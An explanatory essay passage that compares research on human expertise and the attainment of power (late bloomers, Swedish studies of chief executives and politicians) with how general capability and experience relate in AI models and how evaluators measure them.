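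Researchers found that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are mostly different people. The young stars had practised their own discipline intensively and improved fast. The adults who reached world class had usually practised their main discipline less when young, tried several others and improved more gradually. The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers* quotes the researchers' claim that, at the highest levels, peak performance is "negatively associated with early performance".

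The first finding is consistent with early promise being a useful predictor, even though most champions never showed it. If early and adult performance correlated at 0.5, only about 13 percent of the top 1 percent of adults would have been in the top 1 percent when young.

A negative association is harder to explain as a selection effect. Studying only people who became world-class adults would weaken a positive correlation, but would not make it negative if scores follow a bell curve. The correlation could turn negative if early success also helped people get into the datasets. A list of famous musicians might include prodigies with modest adult careers and late starters with brilliant ones, but leave out everyone who was unremarkable at both stages. The pattern also doesn't prove that variety causes later success. Children who sample several disciplines may end up in the one that suits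 them best, or may avoid injury and boredom.

In the review, hours in a single field predict who is good at age 15, but among those who reach the top, a broader start seems to be at least as useful. The review therefore mostly complicates the question of what experience helps, and it doesn't measure general intelligence directly.

### Executives and politicians

Job ratings and chess titles are only indirect measures of power. Occupational level is a closer one, and Schmidt and Hunter's later paper, *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004), presents evidence that mental ability predicts the level people reach. The paper also presents evidence that mental ability predicts how well people perform in their occupation, and does so better than job experience.

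Sweden has unusually good data on people who reach top jobs, because its military tested nearly all young men at about 18. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked these records to nearly all male chief executives of Swedish companies. It examined cognitive ability, height, and "noncognitive" ability, which covers traits such as persistence and emotional stability. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 percent of the population on the three measures combined. Compared with people in other highly skilled professions, chief executives stood out most in noncognitive ability.

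The top 5 percent is a high level but not a rare one. In an earlier version of the study, the same chief executives were in the top 0.2 percent for pay, and their traits accounted for less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and the average. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear "necessary but not sufficient" for reaching the top. "Necessary" is a little strong, because the top-5-percent figure describes the median large-company chief executive, and half were below that. The rest of the explanation presumably lies in experience, ambition, contacts and luck, which the military did not test.

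*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used similar records for Swedish municipal politicians and members of parliament. On average, politicians scored higher than the population on both intelligence and leadership. They also scored higher than others from the same family, and their parents were about as varied in income and occupation as everyone else's. Family money and connections therefore do not explain the difference in ability, at least in Sweden. A country where office depends on wealth or force might select for other traits.

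Together, the Swedish studies suggest that general ability helps people gain power, that social and emotional traits help at least as much among executives, and that most people with all of these traits never hold much power. The number of companies and seats in parliament is limited, so many qualified people will not get a position.

### What carries over to AI

The same statistics apply to AI models. If a skill correlates at 0.84 with the general factor across all models, the correlation will be only 0.53 among leading models whose general-factor scores have 40 percent of the full spread. With a handful of models and noisy tests, evaluators could easily miss a correlation of that size. A weak link between benchmark scores and persuasion among this year's best models is therefore poor evidence that general capability has stopped mattering, just as a weak link between reasoning and rating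 among chess masters is poor evidence that reasoning has stopped mattering in chess.

The human correlations of 0.31 for jobs and 0.24 for chess cannot be used to predict the corresponding figure for AI models. People in the same profession have similar brains and broadly similar schooling, while the AI models in some studies differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more.

Ability and experience are also harder to separate in a model. A person's intelligence is fairly stable by adulthood, and experience then accumulates over decades. A language model gets both from the same initial training, in which it learns much of what has been written about law, medicine and programming before it has done any work in those fields. Job knowledge tests are the best measure of experience in people, because a high score usually means that someone has done the job or trained for it. A model can get the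 same score from reading alone, which may be why knowledge of computer security turned out to be a poor guide to models' skill at attack and defence. Evaluators should therefore rely less on knowledge tests for models than employers do for people, and more on work samples.

In fields where little of the expertise is written down, a model may be closer to a bright beginner than to an expert. The robot studies fit this, since general models are good at deciding where to reach but bad at fast or delicate movements. Text also records what negotiators and executives say they did more fully than what they noticed in the room.

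Copying changes how much expertise is available more than it changes how expertise works. A brilliant human negotiator takes perhaps 20 years to train and eventually retires, whereas a developer that trains one model to negotiate well can run thousands of copies at once and add whatever it learns from their conversations to the next version. If the task gives clear feedback, the copies can do in parallel the practice that would take a person a lifetime. They can also try for many openings at the same time, which weakens the scarcity that makes human power depend so much on luck and timing. AI persuaders have already shown a version of this advantage by out-writing elite debaters who had far more experience of persuasion.

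The largest gap in the comparison concerns the abilities all people share. Every candidate for chief executive can recognise a face, remember last week's meeting, pick up a telephone and sign a contract. Like capabilities that every AI model shares, these abilities hardly show up in correlations. But a model may lack one of these human abilities, or the legal standing to hold a job. Research on people can estimate how much extra intelligence helps someone who already has the other basic human abilities, but the Swedish records include no one comparable to a model that has high general capability and lacks a basic skill.
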